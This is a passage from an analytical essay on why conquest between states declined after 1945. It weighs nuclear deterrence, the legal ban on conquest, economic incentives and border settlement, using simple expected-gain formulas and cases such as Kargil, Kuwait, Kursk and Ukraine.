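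Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for India's restraint, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. The Indian army chief at the time said that political leaders wanted to win international support by showing restraint. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly replied that world opinion could not have held back a government facing an angry public and an election.

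Analysts similarly disagree about Pakistan's motives. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* challenges two analysts who thought the bomb had made Pakistan bolder for a time. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle such questions, and they warn that researchers often study India and Pakistan because the pair seems to fit the paradox.

To test the paradox more widely, Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial comparison for each of three rival pairs. They combined other pairs into a mixture whose history of conflict roughly matched the real pair's until the second rival acquired nuclear weapons, and then compared the two histories after that point. Their stand-in for India and Pakistan, for example, was 57% Egypt and Israel, 32% Greece and Turkey, and small shares of two Latin American pairs.

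Bailo and Goldsmith date Pakistan's emergence as a nuclear power to 1990. After that year, conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the stand-in's level. Conflict between China and India did not rise after 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower after 2006 than the stand-in predicted, although Bailo and Goldsmith had only four years of data for that period. The North Korean result also counts against Powell's version, which predicts more conflict when the weaker side cares more about the outcome.

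The paradox may be clearer in indirect wars between nuclear states, which most earlier studies did not count separately. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found significantly more of it between pairs of nuclear states. That fits the Cold War, when the superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan but avoided fighting each other. Such wars can change who governs a country without moving its borders.

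Nuclear-armed states still clash directly. In May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days, some of them deep inside each other's territory, but neither side took any land.

### Attacks on nuclear states

Several states without nuclear weapons have attacked territory held by states that had them. Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982, thirty years after Britain became a nuclear power. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which by then almost certainly had nuclear weapons, to recover land they had lost in 1967. Jervis notes that Syria nearly drove the Israelis off the Golan Heights, and that Israel had no reason to be confident the Syrians would stop there.

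The boldest recent seizure of a nuclear power's territory was in Kursk, a region of western Russia. Ukrainian troops took roughly 1,000 square kilometres there in August 2024, the first foreign occupation of Russian soil since the Second World War. Russia had repeatedly hinted at nuclear use during the war, but it responded with conventional forces, later joined by North Korean soldiers, and had recovered nearly all of the land by the spring of 2025. Ukraine said it did not intend to keep Kursk, so this was not an attempt at conquest in the strict sense.

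Craig and Amadae object that critics use such cases against a claim that supporters of the nuclear revolution never made. The theory is about major war between nuclear powers, and neither Argentina nor Syria had nuclear weapons. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it narrows what deterrence can explain about borders. A nuclear strike over the Falklands or Kursk would have been far out of proportion to the loss, and the attackers could count on that. Britain and Russia retook the land with conventional forces. Avey also argues that when only one side has nuclear weapons, there is less fear that events will get out of control.

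### Borders without nuclear protection

The main weakness of deterrence as a general explanation is its limited reach. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only about six pairs of them share a land border, counting China and Pakistan, which meet in disputed Kashmir. Direct nuclear deterrence therefore covers about 2% of the more than 300 pairs of neighbouring states. American guarantees protect many more countries, mainly in Europe and East Asia, but most of Africa, Latin America and southern Asia has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear guarantor.

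South American states have also taken no large territories from one another since 1945. Before then, Paraguay won most of the disputed Chaco region from Bolivia in a war that ended in 1935, and Peru gained a large disputed area after invading Ecuador in 1941. Peru and Ecuador fought again in 1995, over a small stretch of jungle, and settled the border three years later. The United States has a defence treaty with much of the region, but nobody expected it to threaten Peru with nuclear weapons to protect Ecuador.

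Africa is weaker evidence of a decline in conquest, because European empires ruled most of it before 1945, so there were few independent neighbours to compare. But its new states also rarely conquered each other, although many had small armies, long borders and no nuclear protector.

Supporters of the deterrence explanation can answer that nuclear powers restrained their clients to avoid being drawn into local wars. This probably mattered in the Middle East, where the United States and the Soviet Union pressed their allies to stop fighting in 1973. But the superpowers also supplied the weapons for many local wars, and when their rivalry ended, conquest did not return to its 1930s level. Border disputes between poor countries with no powerful patrons carried almost no nuclear risk in any decade.

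The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Lieber and Press estimate that the Soviet Union could not count on retaliating after an American first strike until the early 1960s. If conquest declined because both sides could reliably retaliate, the decline should have begun then, not in the late 1940s. American nuclear superiority may have deterred some attacks before that, but it did not prevent the invasion of South Korea in 1950.

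Nuclear deterrence is therefore a plausible reason why the great powers stopped invading each other and each other's closest allies, though the statistics cannot confirm it. For most of the world's borders, q was close to zero throughout, so whatever protected them must have made land less valuable, made conquest harder or more damaging to the attacker, or persuaded governments not to attempt it.

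## The legal ban on conquest and its enforcement

The legal ban on conquest formally protects the many borders that nuclear weapons never covered. It applies to Paraguay and Chad as much as to France. Governments do not always obey it, and enforcement has varied with the strength of the offender and the interests of the United States.

### How conquest lost its legal effect

In the nineteenth century, a state that conquered land and held it firmly could acquire valid title to it, meaning legal ownership that other governments recognised. Defenders of this rule knew that it rewarded aggressors, but argued that it ended wars sooner because a settled title left less to fight about.

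Latin American states were the first to campaign against conquest. They began renouncing it among themselves in 1810, and the new republics adopted the old Spanish administrative boundaries as their borders. At a conference of American states in 1889–90, every participant except the United States supported a declaration that conquest was inadmissible.

After the First World War, members of the League of Nations promised in Article 10 of its Covenant to respect and defend each other's territorial integrity. The Covenant still allowed some wars, and lawyers disagreed about whether the winner of a lawful war could keep conquered land. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 outlawed war except in self-defence but did not mention territory. Its negotiators had dropped a passage that would have banned annexation.

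In 1931 Japan seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and then set up a nominally independent state there. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise changes made by aggression. This policy, known as the Stimson doctrine, withheld legal recognition of the conquest, but Japan kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

Governments applied non-recognition selectively. According to *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022), President Franklin Roosevelt was willing to recognise Germany's conquest of Austria if that would limit war in Europe, but he was later willing to delay an alliance with the Soviet Union rather than recognise its rule over the Baltic states. The United States never recognised the Baltic annexations, so in 1991 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could present their independence as the return of states that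 had never legally ceased to exist.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, adopted in 1945, forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. States may still fight in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and the Charter does not say who owns land taken in a lawful war. The British lawyer Robert Jennings argued in 1946 that the Allies could lawfully have annexed Germany. Former colonies pressed to close this gap in the Charter because the great powers had the most say over which wars counted as lawful. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state may acquire territory by force or the threat of it, however the war began.

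Regional agreements reinforced the ban. When African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the colonial borders, most of them ruled several ethnic groups whose homelands crossed those borders, so one successful territorial claim could have encouraged claims against all of these governments. Somalia rejected the agreement and in 1977 invaded Ethiopia to take a region inhabited by Somalis. The Soviet Union, which had been Somalia's patron, backed Ethiopia, and the invasion failed within a year. Moscow had reasons other than the border agreement to prefer Ethiopia, which was much larger and had a new Marxist government.

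### What a conqueror loses

A ban can make conquest less profitable even for a government that doesn't respect the law. A conqueror without legal title can station troops and collect taxes, but foreign banks, airlines and investors may stay away. Turkey has occupied northern Cyprus since 1974, and no other country recognises the state it supports there, so flights from elsewhere have to stop in Turkey first. Other governments may also impose sanctions on a conqueror or send an army against it.

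These penalties fit into the earlier condition for attack, leaving out the nuclear risk:

p(1 − r)uV − C − S > 0

V is still the value of the land, p the chance of winning it, and C the cost of fighting. The new terms are u, the share of the land's value that the conqueror can use without legal title; r, the chance that a coalition takes the land back; and S, the cost of sanctions.

In the earlier example, land worth 10, a 0.8 chance of winning and fighting costs of 4 gave an expected gain of 4. Suppose the conqueror can use only 70% of the land's value, has a one in four chance of losing it to a coalition and loses 1 to sanctions. The expected gain becomes 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 × 10 − 4 − 1 = −0.8. Any one of these penalties on its own would have left the attack profitable.

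Small seizures are harder to deter. If the land is worth 1 and fighting costs 0.1, the lack of legal title cuts the expected gain only from 0.7 to 0.46. Few governments would impose sanctions or send troops over an uninhabited reef.

### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and overran it within two days. Its war with Iran had left Iraq heavily in debt, partly to Kuwait, and the two countries together held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves. The Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion and banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August. When Iraq announced the annexation of Kuwait on 8 August, the Council unanimously declared it void.

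Iraq stayed in Kuwait for more than five months despite the embargo and its lack of legal title. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised force if Iraq remained beyond 15 January 1991. The American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January, launched its main ground attack on 24 February and drove the Iraqi army out in about 100 hours. The coalition annexed no Iraqi land, but Iraq later had to accept a border that a UN commission marked out, and it paid about $52 billion in compensation, the last of it in 2022.

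Conditions for enforcement were unusually good. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union voted with the United States, and oil importers had their own reasons to want Iraq out of Kuwait. Many poorer states supported the campaign because their own borders depended on the ban on conquest, though they also asked why the UN did not do as much for the Palestinians.

The Security Council also called on Indonesia to leave East Timor in 1975, but no coalition formed. Australia later recognised the annexation, and Indonesia stayed for 24 years. No coalition has tried to expel Russia from Ukraine either. Fazal points out that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. So r in the condition above depends on the attacker's strength and friends as well as on what it has done.

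### Evidence that the ban worked

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that states had become much less likely to change borders by force. *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2006) summarises his evidence, which includes 93 territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 and 40 between 1946 and 2000. Territory was redistributed in about 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. Zacher found no major successful conquest after 1975.

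Zacher's figures imply about 0.3 territorial wars a year before 1946 and 0.7 afterwards. He used different criteria for the two periods, so the figures do not show that such wars became more common, but they give no sign that states stopped attempting conquest. Hensel and colleagues therefore argue that failed attempts should also count against a norm that forbids force. By their count, 13 of the later conflicts began after 1975, when Zacher thought the norm was strongest.

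Hensel and colleagues also found that treaties guaranteeing territorial integrity in general were associated with less high-intensity conflict over land, while those banning only forcible changes were associated with more low-level conflict, perhaps because neighbours who already expect trouble are more likely to sign them.

In *The Internationalists* (2017), the American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro trace the decline of conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact. They calculate that an average state's chance of suffering a conquest in any year fell from 1.33% between 1816 and 1928 (about once in 75 years) to 0.17% after 1948 (once in nearly 600 years). The comparison leaves out the two decades after the pact, when Japan, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union all conquered neighbours. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the victors reversed most of those conquests. But reversing them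 took a world war, and the Soviet Union kept much of what it had taken.

Fazal points to the sharp fall in violent state deaths after 1945, which she attributes largely to the norm against conquest. She accepts that the horrors of the Second World War, nuclear weapons and growing trade helped the norm become established.

A more recent study casts doubt on whether the ban protected the poorer countries that most needed it. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, covers the developing world and includes "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without recognition as states. Lemke found that contenders became less likely to cease to exist after 1945, but recognised states in the developing world did not. One would expect the opposite from a rule that protects recognised states. According to a review published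 by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, his findings are nevertheless closer to the idea of a rule-based international society than to realism, the school that explains state behaviour mainly by power.

### A ban on conquest or a fear of war

The small seizures in Altman's data are a problem for the norm because the ban covers islands as well as provinces. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, he argues that most of the evidence for the norm fails when tested with his data, and that conquest declined because war did, rather than the reverse.

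The UN's record of condemning conquests is also evidence that the norm against them was not strong. According to the Jerusalem Center's summary, the Security Council or General Assembly condemned fewer than a third of post-war conquests, and open acceptance was as common as condemnation. If so, a government planning a conquest had little reason to expect a united response.

But a legal ban could produce the same pattern as a fear of war if other states punish large violations more than small ones. In the numerical example, the penalties deter the conquest of a province but not the seizure of a reef. Altman's evidence rules out a norm that restrains every seizure equally, but it is less decisive against a norm whose force depends on how other states are likely to react.

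Large wars that ended without annexation are harder to explain by fear of war alone. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Each occupied the capital and installed a new government, but neither annexed the country. They had already gone to war, so avoiding war cannot have been their reason for not annexing. The legal ban on conquest is a plausible explanation, but so is the expense of governing millions of hostile people.

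O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, examines other changes that accompanied the decline of conquest. States now issue fewer declarations of war and sign fewer peace treaties, and wars increasingly take the form of faits accomplis whose results other states often refuse to recognise as legal. A norm about territory does not easily explain why declarations of war have declined. If war itself has become illegitimate, governments have reason to call it something else, and they find it harder to turn a victory into a recognised settlement.

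### Empires that spared each other

Before the League of Nations, limits on conquest protected only some holders of land. In *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) finds that European states took no territory from each other's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914. In the previous century, competition over colonies had accounted for 14% of wars between European powers. But Europeans also conquered much of Africa and Asia between 1815 and 1914.

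Goettlich attributes this to European governments recognising each other as "civilised" and denying that status to the people they conquered. Within Europe, nationalists could justify a war by claiming to unite a people divided by a border, as Italians and Germans did. Europeans did not accept such claims in the colonies, so they had fewer excuses for taking colonial land from each other.

Two crises tested this restraint. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, in territory that Britain had promised to defend. Britain came close to war, but a joint boundary commission kept working, and Russia gave up other land in exchange for Panjdeh. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda on the upper Nile before a much stronger Anglo-Egyptian force. Each government argued at length that the law was on its side, and France eventually withdrew.

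Panjdeh fits Goettlich's argument better than Fashoda does. Britain had overwhelming military superiority and refused to negotiate until the French left Fashoda, so ordinary fear could explain the outcome. The finding also depends on who counts as European, since the United States took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898. Goettlich accepts that the restraint was possible because active colonial rivals were not fighting each other in Europe, but points out that colonial disputes had helped cause European wars in the eighteenth century.

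Weakness alone did not decide which states lost land. The great powers promised in 1856 to respect the Ottoman Empire's territorial integrity, yet European states kept taking its provinces, and Italy seized what is now western Libya in 1911. Belgium was a much smaller power, but other Europeans left its colonies alone. Similarly, Fazal found that African and Asian states that had signed only trade agreements with the colonial powers were more likely to die than states elsewhere that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates.

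A rule against conquest can protect the possessions of those who recognise each other while leaving everyone else open to attack. The ban after 1945 covered far more people because former colonies became states and helped write it. Would-be conquerors still try to exclude their targets from it, as when Vladimir Putin says Ukraine is not a real state.

### The role of the United States

American alliances protected dozens of countries, and American troops did most of the fighting to free Kuwait. But the United States tolerated seizures by its partners, including Israel in 1967 and Turkey in 1974. Under Donald Trump it went further, recognising Israeli sovereignty over Syria's Golan Heights in 2019 and Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in 2020. These decisions gave conquerors some of the recognition that the Stimson doctrine had tried to withhold.

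In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) argue that Trump's threats to take territory could help bring back wars of conquest, and they call on other states to defend the ban together. The legal scholars Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi argue that, in the response to the war in Ukraine, the ban has become caught up in a contest over American dominance, so states that resent that dominance do little to defend the ban.

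Votes at the United Nations suggest that support for the ban is broad but shallow. In 2014, 100 states backed a General Assembly resolution against Russia's annexation of Crimea, with 11 against and 58 abstaining. In October 2022, 143 condemned Russia's claim to four more Ukrainian regions, with 5 against and 35 abstaining. Voting for a resolution requires little of a state, however, and most of the 143 imposed no sanctions.

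Goettlich replied to Brunk and Hakimi that many of these governments are trying to reconcile territorial integrity with other principles, such as neutrality. The ban on conquest might then no longer be absolute, but it could still limit conquest as one principle among several. For example, a Russian appeal to self-determination would carry little weight as a justification for conquering Mongolia, where few Russians live. Goettlich also thought the United States could hardly cite Ukraine credibly as a precedent for conquering Greenland. Trump later justified his threats over the island by appealing to American security, which required no such precedent.

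### Whether violations weaken the ban

A violation can strengthen a rule if other states punish the violator, as they did after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Fazal writes that "norms are nourished by enforcement" and thinks the weak response to Russia's seizure of Crimea probably encouraged Putin to go further. That is plausible, but nobody can know what he would have done if the response had been stronger.

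One conquest may make another seem more acceptable. In an experiment by Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), Chinese respondents prompted to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. But the experiment measured opinions, not the decisions of a government that would have to fight the war.

In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) suggests that small seizures of territory may do more damage than attempts to take whole countries, because they provoke weaker responses and so make conquest seem normal. One of her examples, Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, is awkward because nearly all governments already regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan.

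Fazal thinks the norm still has some force as long as violators feel obliged to make excuses. Rwanda, for instance, denies involvement in the fighting by the M23 rebels in eastern Congo. She argues that a settlement in Ukraine would do the norm less harm if the land Russia holds remained legally Ukrainian, much as most governments still treat Abkhazia and South Ossetia as parts of Georgia. Formal American recognition of Russian gains would be worse, because the state that once led enforcement of the norm would be approving a conqueror's legal title.

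If the United States gives up that role, Fazal thinks China might take it over, perhaps after absorbing Taiwan and securing its claims in the South China Sea. The United States likewise completed its own expansion across North America before Woodrow Wilson began promoting territorial integrity during the First World War.

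## Economic incentives and the stability of settled borders

Deterrence and law restrain governments that would otherwise take land. Some political scientists argue that many governments no longer want more, because land adds less to a rich country's income than it once did. Others argue that borders become more stable with age, as people on both sides come to rely on them. If either is right, a border can last even where no army or court enforces it.

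### What a conqueror gains from a modern economy

An army that captures a wheat field can take next year's harvest no matter who farms it. In a modern economy, most income comes from trained people, firms and trade, so a conqueror needs the inhabitants to cooperate. They can strike, work slowly, withhold what they know or leave. Trade is also a cheaper way to get what a country lacks. Japan went to war in 1941 partly to secure oil, but after 1945 it grew rich while buying its oil from abroad.

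The value of the land in the condition for attack, V, can be split up:

V = R + eH − G

R is what the land yields regardless of who lives there, such as crops or oil. H is what the inhabitants produce with their skills, e is the share of H that the conqueror can take, and G is the cost of policing and running the territory.

Suppose a farming province has R = 8, H = 2 and G = 1, and a conqueror can take half of what people produce (e = 0.5). The province is worth 8 + 1 − 1 = 8 to the conqueror. After it industrialises, H rises to 40 and G to 10. If the conqueror can still take half, the province is worth 8 + 20 − 10 = 18. If people resist so well that the conqueror gets only a tenth (e = 0.1), it is worth 8 + 4 − 10 = 2. With these invented numbers, economic growth makes conquest either much more or much less attractive, depending on e.

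The American political scientist Peter Liberman thought that e could be high. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he studied five occupations of industrial societies: Germany's in the two world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and make the population work for them. City dwellers depend on wages and rations because they grow no food, so an occupier can make them choose between work and hunger. Cameras and databases also help the police at least as much as they help rebels. Liberman concluded that development had made conquest more profitable, and that valuing a vassal's economy at half that of a committed ally was a conservative estimate.

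He blamed the poor returns from Belgium in the First World War, and from the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, on occupiers who were not ruthless enough. This explanation is hard to test without a way to measure ruthlessness separately from its results. He also left the costs of winning the war and of later sanctions out of his calculations, and accepted that conquest usually does not pay once they are included.

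### Brooks's reply

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) agreed that people do not always resist, but thought Liberman's cases made conquest look too easy. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had beaten and held. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and whatever made it easy to defeat may also have made it easy to exploit. Britain might have been much harder to exploit if Germany had conquered it.

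The only case from after 1945 also fits Liberman's argument badly. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but later subsidised its satellites. A 1988 report put the subsidy at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov. Liberman argued that the East Europeans spent more than this on armies that served Moscow. Brooks doubted that those armies would have been loyal in a war.

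Brooks then argued that conquest would bring in less even if nobody resisted. In 1945 Soviet troops could dismantle a German factory and ship it home, but many modern machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. An occupier cannot convincingly promise not to confiscate profits, so few investors would fund risky new products. Skilled work is also hard to supervise. A foreman can count the bricks a worker lays but can't easily tell whether an engineer is idle or thinking, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

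Companies have also spread production across many countries. An invader might once have captured a whole car industry, but today it might get only a gearbox factory, because the engines and bodies are made elsewhere. The factory's customers would look for a safer supplier, and its foreign owner would stop improving it. Money is easier to move than factories. When Iraqi forces searched bank computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already gone abroad by electronic transfer.

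Spreading production can also make one place more valuable, if everyone else depends on it. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. But its factories rely on Dutch machines, American software and foreign customers, so an invader that captured them might be unable to keep them running. The invader might still gain by denying the chips to its rivals, a motive that Brooks's argument about profits does not cover.

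Foreign investment is another alternative to conquest. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks wrote that the United States therefore had no reason to conquer Canada. Donald Trump's later talk of annexing it suggests that a leader may want territory for reasons other than profit.

Brooks limited his argument to the most advanced economies, so it explains little about borders in Africa or much of Latin America. He admitted that he could not test it directly because nobody had conquered such an economy since 1945. The argument also depends on skilled people being hard to replace, which automation could change.

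### Whether states that need land less seek it less

Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, tested the economic argument on a wider range of states. They expected states that depend on land rents, meaning income from owning land or what lies under it, to seek territory, and states that depend on making goods to seek access to distant markets. As they expected, when states came to depend less on territory, they became less likely to fight over it and invested more in forces that could operate far from home. The pattern held after allowing for regime type, economic development, threats and geography.

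*Resources and Territorial Claims*, a study of claims in South America between 1830 and 2001, finds that states were less likely to claim land with oil or minerals. Its explanation is that mines and oil wells enrich a few people, so the rest of the country has little reason to support the claim. A leader can unite people more easily behind land with historical or strategic value.

Both findings could be true. A landowning elite may push for expansion because it lives on rents, even if the land its government claims has no oil. But if governments mostly claim land for its history, a fall in the land's economic value will not make them give up the claim.

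Another puzzle is why powerful countries no longer conquer oil-rich states. A few thousand workers can run a large oilfield, so the inhabitants have little to withhold, and R in the formula above is large. Coe and Markowitz (2021) point out in *Crude Calculations* that existing theories could not explain the lack of conquest. Their explanation starts with the conqueror's economy. A more productive country gives up more for every worker or machine it diverts to conquest, but needs to divert fewer of them. Productivity can therefore make conquest more or less profitable, depending on which effect is larger.

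### How a border becomes worth keeping

Two neighbours can also gain from an agreed border, wherever it runs. People need to know which police force will come, which state they owe taxes to and which courts will enforce a contract. Simmons, in *Trade and Territorial Conflict*, treats a settled border as an institution that gives both sides this certainty. A dispute can close crossings, make customs officers hostile and keep investors away.

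Suppose two states could draw their border along either of two rivers. Each gains 3 a year if both accept the river it prefers, 2 if both accept the other river, and nothing while they disagree. If the less favoured state disputes a settled border, it gives up 2 a year in the hope of later gaining an extra 1 a year. It would lose 20 over a ten-year dispute and, even if it won, would need another twenty years to make up the loss. Disputing the border is more attractive if the state can win quickly, as an attacker attempting a fait accompli hopes to do.

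Simmons estimated how much border disputes reduced trade for 36 pairs of Latin American countries between 1967 and 2000. Simmons started from a standard model in which trade rises with the size of two economies and falls with the distance between them, then added whether the two countries disputed their border. Comparing each pair with itself over time kept permanent obstacles, such as mountains and jungle, from distorting the result. A dispute cut trade by about 36% (a fall of 0.45 in its natural logarithm). The loss was about $35 million a year for Peru and Ecuador and $326 million a year for Argentina and Chile. The effect remained when Simmons allowed for threats and fighting.

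Settlement may not explain all of the extra trade. Six of the seven pairs that settled during the period did so in the 1990s, when governments across the region were also opening their economies. Simmons controlled for each country's general openness to trade, but a government that wants better relations with a neighbour may settle the border and encourage trade between the two countries at the same time.

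Populations also adjust to borders. After the Second World War, about 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from Eastern Europe, many from land that became Polish. For decades their organisations in West Germany campaigned against accepting the loss. But the refugees built new lives, their children had never lived in the lost towns, and in 1990 Germany confirmed the border with Poland by treaty. In *Holding the World Together?* (2025), Schultz describes several such processes. Secession changed some borders to fit the people living there. Elsewhere, minorities who stayed often assimilated, and others left by choice or were driven out by ethnic cleansing, so the violence that followed a border's creation can be why it later became calm.

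Resentment can also outlast the people who suffered the loss. Hungary lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War, and a century later Viktor Orbán was still appealing to nostalgia for it. Schultz considers Hungary the hardest test of Europe's stability, because nationalist feeling there competes with the benefits of belonging to the EU and NATO.

### New disputes on old borders

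Schultz measured how often neighbouring states begin a territorial dispute. The risk falls sharply with how long two states have been neighbours and how long they have gone without a dispute. After two decades of peace, new disputes become extremely rare.

He also estimated the state of the world's borders in 2025. The pair counts below are approximate, except for the 24 in the last row, which you can use to work out the rest.

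| Share of neighbouring pairs | Number of pairs | State of the border |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 270 | No dispute ever, or the last one ended at least 20 years ago |
| 6% | about 20 | The last dispute ended within the past 20 years |
| 7% | about 24 | A claim remains, but neither side has threatened or used force over it for at least 20 years |
| 7% | 24 | A claim remains, and at least one side has threatened or used force over it in the past 20 years |

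The largest group includes former enemies as well as states that never quarrelled over land. France and Germany, for example, fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and Alsace changed hands in each. India and Bangladesh settled their border in 2015, when they exchanged more than 160 enclaves. Morocco's claim to the Spanish cities of Ceuta and Melilla probably counts as dormant, since the last armed confrontation was over a nearby islet in 2002. India and Pakistan belong in the last row, as do Russia and Ukraine.

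A border with no recorded claim in these figures may still be a source of grievance. Schultz drew partly on a data set that counts a claim only when a recognised government explicitly demands territory belonging to another state (Hensel and Frederick, 2017, *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*). It excludes a nationalist party's maps and a president's private wishes. Russia recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 treaty but seized Crimea in 2014. Schultz describes the Russian longing for Crimea as dormant until an opportunity arose.

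### Whether age makes borders calm

Borders may become more peaceful with age, or old borders may have lasted because the neighbours never had much to fight over. If they lasted because there was little to fight over, a dangerous border would not become safer with time.

A simple example shows how misleading the pattern could be. If 80 of 100 new borders each have a constant 0.1% chance of a dispute per year and the other 20 each have a constant 10% chance, the average risk in the first year is 2.1%. After twenty years, about 78 of the safer borders but only two or three of the dangerous ones will have had no dispute. The average risk among the borders without a dispute is then 0.4%, about four-fifths lower, although no border has become safer.

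Schultz also finds that the risk falls with time among pairs of states that once had a dispute. This is harder to explain the same way, because these states clearly had something to fight over. Still, the disputes that governments manage to settle may be the easier ones.

The choice of line also seems to matter. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, studied the new international borders of the twentieth century and found fewer disputes where they followed older administrative boundaries. All these borders were new, so their age as international borders cannot explain the difference. People already knew the administrative lines and had organised their affairs around them, which fits Simmons's argument. But the difference may also arise because governments already on good terms find it easier to agree on an existing line. Borders that follow administrative lines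 can still be disputed, as in the case of Ukraine's border with Russia, which was once an administrative boundary inside the Soviet Union.

Democracy is less likely to be a hidden cause of the peace along settled borders. If democracies were both better at settling borders and less inclined to fight, settled borders would tend to be more peaceful even if settlement itself had no effect. But Gibler and Owsiak, in *Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919-2000*, found little evidence that democracies were more likely to settle their borders, and found that two neighbours were rarely both democracies before settling their border.

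The weakest part of the argument is the link between economic gain and the decision to keep a border. According to *Borders, Conflict, and Trade* (2015), a review of the research, scholars know that conflict reduces trade, but know less about whether the hope of trade leads governments to settle disputes and respect the result. Simmons's figures show what a dispute costs, but not whether that cost persuaded anyone to end one.

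If settled borders are self-enforcing, they should remain undisputed when outside powers are too busy to enforce them. European history gives some reason to doubt this. Abramson and Carter, in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes*, found that states made most territorial claims in Europe when the great powers there were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. Some governments had evidently been waiting for a chance. The evidence from Latin America is more encouraging. Schultz notes that no settled border there came back into dispute during the Second World War. Peru invaded Ecuador in 1941, but the two countries had never settled their border. The United States remained the strongest power in the region throughout the war, however, so this was not a full test of what happens when outside restraint disappears.

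## What the border explanations imply for hierarchies

Deterrence, law, economics and the gradual settlement of borders can each explain part of the decline of conquest. These explanations make different predictions about when conquest should have declined, how large the remaining seizures should be and which neighbours should have stopped taking land.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected size of seizures | States most affected | Fit with the record |
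|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | From the early 1960s, when both superpowers could retaliate | Large attacks stop, small ones continue | Nuclear powers and their allies | Good for the great powers, poor for South America and Africa |
| Legal ban | After 1928 or 1945 | All sizes fall, or mainly large ones if only those bring penalties | All recognised states | Wide enough reach, but uneven enforcement and many small seizures |
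| Economics | Gradual, as countries industrialise | Seizures for profit fall, those for prestige continue | Rich states | Plausible for rich states, weak for poor regions |
| Settlement | Border by border, over about two decades | All sizes fall | Neighbours that agree on a border | Explains why old borders stay calm, but not the early decline |

The timing of the decline in conquest fits poorly with both the bomb and the Kellogg-Briand Pact as explanations. Hathaway and Shapiro date the end of frequent conquest to 1928, but *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* points out that conquest had almost stopped by March 1921, when the war between Poland and Soviet Russia ended. Exceptions included Ibn Saud's conquest of the kingdom of Hejaz in 1924–25, and the lull ended when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. The League Covenant may have contributed to the lull, but so may exhaustion after the First World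 War.

Deterrence best explains why the great powers stopped invading each other. The legal ban better explains why weak states without a nuclear protector survived, and why states chose not to annex countries their armies had already occupied. Economics may explain why rich states leave weaker neighbours alone, but not why states still seize nearly worthless land. Altman and Lee trace those seizures largely to officers' career ambitions. Settling borders helps keep them calm, but it can't have started the decline in conquest, because many borders in Africa and Asia were new when conquest was already becoming rare.

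The ban may have changed how governments present war more than whether they fight. *Is War in Decline* (2025), a review of the research, reaches that conclusion about international norms and laws. For example, Russia denied involvement while it was seizing Crimea.

The causes may also have worked together. In the earlier example, land worth 10, a 0.8 chance of winning and losses of 4 from fighting gave an expected gain of 4. Suppose economic change cuts the land's value to 8, a coalition has a one in five chance of reversing the conquest, and the attacker faces a 0.2% risk of nuclear damage worth 1,000. Any one of these changes alone would leave an expected gain of at least 2. Together they give 0.8 × 0.8 × 8 − 4 − 2 = −0.88, an expected loss. Removing any one of them would restore an expected gain, so nobody could credit just one with protecting the border.

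Governments rarely consider whether moving a long-settled border would be worth the risk of war. Fear of war may keep a border in place for a few decades, after which people may accept it out of habit, as with Germany's border with Poland. People could also come to accept a hierarchy out of habit after rulers had first defended it with AI.

### Four ways to protect a hierarchy

These explanations suggest four reasons a hierarchy might last within a society: challenging it is too dangerous, a rule denies challengers the gains, a challenge isn't worth making, or people's habits make the existing ranking convenient.

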